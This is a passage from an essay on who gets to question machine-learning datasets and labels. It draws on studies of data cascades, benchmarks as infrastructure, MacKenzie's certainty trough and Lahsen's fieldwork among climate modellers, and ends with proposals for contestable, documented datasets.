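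*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why builders behave like this. In mid-2020 the Google team interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were developing AI for uses such as detecting cancer and landslides. They asked about "data cascades", in which a problem with the data compounds and does damage later. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one, and 45 per cent reported two or more in a single project.

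In one example, developers trained models to detect eye disease on very clean images, because clean images gave high scores. In use, the models failed on images with small specks of dust. Someone who had taken such pictures in a busy clinic might have predicted this, but the developers could not tell from the scores.

The interviewees knew that data quality mattered and cared about the people their systems were meant to help. They were free to question their data, but their field treated that work as merely operational and gave credit to people who built new models. The percentages are based on people's recollections of their own projects. A cascade could be anything from expensive repeated work to harm to a community, so the percentages show that builders often run into data problems late, but not how often those problems ruin a project.

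### When a dataset becomes part of the furniture

Convention is strongest where a dataset has become a standard. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) compares such datasets to infrastructure, the equipment and routines that other work depends on. People stop noticing infrastructure only when it works well for them. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star gave the example of stairs, which most visitors to a building hardly notice but which keep a person in a wheelchair from getting in.

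A standard dataset can be invisible to a researcher who only needs a score. It is a daily concern for whoever maintains the files, and it may be an obstacle for someone who doesn't fit its categories. This view is close to the relational definition of black-boxing, but adds that a person's position helps determine what they take for granted. Denton and colleagues were proposing a research programme, so they offer this as a way of looking at datasets, not as a measured result.

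Standard datasets have been compared to the fruit fly in biology. Fruit flies are cheap, available and easy to handle, so biologists know a great deal about them, but they may know less about the biology that fruit flies represent poorly. Once a field settles on a benchmark, its researchers come to treat a better score as progress. If a researcher doubts the benchmark and leaves it out, her work is hard to compare with anyone else's.

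Peer reviewers could change this by asking for other evidence before they recommend a paper, but mostly they seem not to. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) observe in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that papers tend to rely entirely on standard datasets, even in the applications sections of leading conferences. At another conference, which has focused on AI in actual use for more than three decades, authors typically offer more varied evidence. So the subject does not force researchers to rely only on standard datasets. Kou and colleagues argue this without giving counts for either kind of conference.

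Before TESLA's shared benchmark, each group's algorithm had ranked first in that group's own tests. Reviewers who insist on a common test protect readers from this, but readers then have to rely on a test that may have its own flaws.

If a paper reports a closed model's score, the reviewer can't check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, and usually the paper's authors can't either. The reviewer can reject the paper, but that puts no pressure on the company that trained the model to disclose the answer.

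### Buyers, users and people on the receiving end

Buyers' powers depend on what they buy. The clients in Sofia and Buenos Aires bought labels made to order and could have any label changed without giving a reason. A company that buys access to a finished model can run its own tests, negotiate, or go to another supplier, but it can't make the developer relabel anything.

Professional users often have their own evidence, such as the patient's scan or the client's accounts. The lung radiologists who overruled their AI tool did so one patient at a time. Nothing in the study suggests that the tool changed as a result, so the next doctor would have encountered the same mistake.

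A person whom a model misclassifies may have the best evidence of the error but be the least able to use it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a thief. Williams knew he was not the man in the picture, but the officers had no particular reason to believe him, since a guilty man would also have denied it. He needed somebody who was obliged to check. Kou and colleagues cite his case alongside research papers that had called the technology convenient or close to human performance.

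They also point out that people affected by a model, and the journalists and campaigners who help them, must learn the technical language before anyone takes their objections seriously. Machine learning researchers, however, can have successful careers without learning anything about the lives of the people they classify.

| Position | Can see | May question | Cost of a challenge | If they are right |
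|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Items and instructions, often not the purpose | How to apply a category | Time, sometimes unpaid | The client decides whether anything changes |
| Dataset author | Nearly everything, including disagreements | Nearly everything | Money and a later release | The data improves |
| Model builder | The released labels, if the data is public | The labels | Time that earns little credit | Often corrects only a private copy |
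| Peer reviewer | The paper, and sometimes the data | The paper's evidence | Hours of extra reading | One paper changes, the dataset stays |
| Buyer of a finished model | Scores and its own trials | Performance and price | Testing, or a change of supplier | Better terms or another product |
| Professional user | One output, and separate evidence about the case | That output | Minutes on every case | This case comes out right |
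| Person classified | Often only the decision | Their own result, where the law allows it | Possibly years | One decision changes |

The table is simplified, and its entries for reviewers and buyers rest on less evidence than those for labellers and builders. Still, only the dataset author can both see how the labels were produced and change them for everyone. People at later stages can mostly correct only a single paper, contract or case, and labellers have to ask for changes.

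### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a general pattern for who doubts a technology. Nobody had ever fired a nuclear missile over the North Pole at the Soviet Union, so officials had to infer how accurate one would be from test flights along other routes, much as a team infers from held-out tweets how its classifier will do on new ones.

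The specialists who produced the accuracy figures knew how much they had assumed. People who supported the missile programme and used the figures without having worked on them were more confident. The strongest doubts came from people committed to alternatives to the missiles. Barry Goldwater, who wanted the United States to rely more on bombers, made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

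A graph of uncertainty against distance from the people who produce the knowledge starts fairly high, falls for committed users and rises again for opponents. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough and returned to it in his 1998 chapter *The Certainty Trough*.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen questioned the pattern in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), based on fieldwork among scientists who build climate models. Meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, who wanted to test the models against their knowledge of weather, complained to her that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". Lahsen concluded that people further from the work sometimes knew of limitations that the modellers were unwilling, and perhaps unable, to face. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer, because a person who builds one part of a climate model uses the other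 parts.

Lahsen described modellers joking about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whenever its data disagreed with their model. The joke can be interpreted in different ways. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quoted it as a sign of the modellers' attitude. One reader objected that such jokes are "a tribute to uncertainty not a denial of it".

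An anthropologist who spoke to climate scientists and policy makers in 2019 reports in *A Journey into Model Land*, published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology, that even people who work closely with the models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong. This need not contradict Lahsen, because a modeller can admit that every model is imperfect and still miss the particular fault that a meteorologist would notice.

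### Which pattern fits machine learning

Some of the evidence on machine learning fits the certainty trough. The cancer specialists who helped to build TESLA's benchmark could list its weaknesses, and the medical researchers whom Högberg interviewed assessed their ground truths with some care. At the other end, CK and Robert Williams doubted the outputs that had harmed them. A phone company that acts on a credit score, or a manager who reads only a weekly total of flagged tweets, would fall in the middle, where people doubt least.

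The labellers don't fit MacKenzie's pattern, which predicts that people close to the making of the data will have many doubts about it. Nobody was closer than Ali, who saw every picture, but he did not know what the labels were for and had no reason to think that his opinion would count. Radiologists don't fit very well either. They were users, but they constantly disagreed with their tools because they had made their own diagnosis first.

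Producers and users are even harder to separate here than they were for Lahsen. The developers of the eye disease models produced the models but were users of the images, and they seem to have been most confident about the images. A single measure of distance can't describe their position, because they were close to the model but far from the clinic.

Lahsen's version therefore seems the better guide, with one addition: doubt about machine learning data appears to depend less on how close people are to its production than on whether they have separate evidence and some prospect of getting an answer. This judgement draws on studies that asked different people different questions. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask one dataset's labellers, authors, builders and buyers to estimate the share of wrong labels, then have specialists relabel a sample to see whose estimates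 were closest.

### Too little doubt, or too much of the wrong kind

Under these arrangements, sound objections may go nowhere. The person who audited SWE-Bench Pro alone had all the access the task required, but wrote to its maintainers and got no reply. When OpenAI reported similar faults, it could withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark and be sure that people would notice. OpenAI's advantage was its standing, since both were describing broken tasks in the same public dataset.

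The opposite worry is that people with something to lose will raise doubts to stall. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." In *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, Lahsen describes many media campaigns since the early 1990s to influence Americans' views on climate change, and attributes an important part of them to political interests. She presents this as a problem for scholars who want to make decisions about science more democratic. Letting everyone question the science would include people who have been paid to keep a question open.

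Stalling works because raising a doubt takes much less work than answering it. Anyone can ask in a minute how we know that the labels in TweetEval's hate task are right. A proper answer might require three people to relabel all 2,970 test tweets, which would take them about 74 hours in total at half a minute per tweet. The questioner could then ask how we know that those three people were right.

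A Climate Audit post set Lahsen's sociological account of climate modellers beside an official American report on temperatures in the tropics. Models predicted that the air higher up would warm faster than the surface, but the observations showed the opposite. The report favoured errors in the observations as the explanation, though it called the issue open. The post accused its writers of blaming "their lying eyes", meaning that they doubted the observations rather than the models.

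The climate modeller Isaac Held replied in the comments that when the tropics warm temporarily during El Niño, observations agree with the models and with simple theory that the upper air warms more than the surface. This gave scientists a reason to doubt the long-term measurements without relying on blind faith in the models. Held also said it would be "fascinating and disconcerting" if the measurements turned out to be right.

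The blog's question was fair and received a proper answer. But Lahsen had studied how people regarded their models, so her findings could not show whether the models or the satellites were wrong about the tropics. Similarly, in machine learning, finding that a team took its labels for granted is a reason to check the labels, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

Doubts are better judged by whether the doubter names something others can check and says what result would settle it than by the doubter's motives. A company with an obvious interest can still be right. Suppose the maker of the American health program had objected that diagnoses, too, are a flawed measure of illness. The objection would have been self-serving but true, and Obermeyer and colleagues could have answered it because they also had blood pressure and blood sugar readings. Someone who keeps raising new objections each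 time a check finds no problem has probably stopped looking for an answer.

The first of these two worries has more support in machine learning so far. Miceli and colleagues, Sambasivan and colleagues, and Harvey and colleagues all describe doubts that people did not raise, did not publish or could not pursue. None of them describes an organised campaign to spread false doubts. That could change as lawsuits and regulation involving models increase, because a defendant will have a strong incentive to question the data behind any audit that goes against it.

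### What a fair share of scepticism would take

A fair arrangement would at least let people question what they have evidence about and require someone to answer them. It need not give all seven positions the same powers.

Denton and colleagues call transparency a necessary first step. Drawing on earlier work on contestability, they consider it a hollow victory if people can see inside a system but have no means of changing it. Ali could already see the pictures and the instructions. Publishing both would have let outsiders criticise the list of ethnicities, but it would not have given him any more power to change it.

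Open data also needs somebody with the time to check it. TweetEval's hate task has been public since 2020 and takes an afternoon to read, but checking old labels does little for a researcher's career. Conferences could change that by publishing corrections to well-known datasets and giving researchers as much credit for them as for new datasets.

Questioning data also takes competence, which is not always technical. It might take a clinic worker to think of dust, a native speaker to recognize a slur, or someone from a particular background to notice that the list of ethnicities leaves her out. Kou and colleagues' complaint about who has to learn whose language suggests that dataset makers should seek these people out rather than wait for them to learn enough statistics to contact them.

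Better records would help outsiders work out whom to question. Miceli and colleagues want a dataset's documentation to state whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning is behind the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided that a label was correct. They want the client to keep much of this record, because the labellers never learn most of what it would contain. The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, a summary of research on labelling companies, similarly recommends recording the hierarchies behind the labels as well as the technical details. With such a record, a later user could see that a single client had chosen the seven ethnicities, and could ask that client why.

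The duty to reply is the hardest part, because anyone who wanted to stall could exploit an unlimited one. It could be limited to challenges that name particular items and say what is wrong with them. The maintainers would have to keep, change or remove each item and publish the reason. At five minutes each, a hundred items would take a little over eight hours. The maintainers would not have to act on a general complaint that the labels are subjective, but a run of successful challenges would be good grounds for relabelling a larger sample.

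This would work better for a public benchmark than for a closed model, where outsiders cannot point to specific items. There, the duty might have to fall on an auditor with access, or on a court, as it did for CK. It would also do little for labellers unless somebody paid them for the time they spent raising queries. In Sofia, a labeller who stopped to query the list of ethnicities would have finished fewer pictures that day and earned less.
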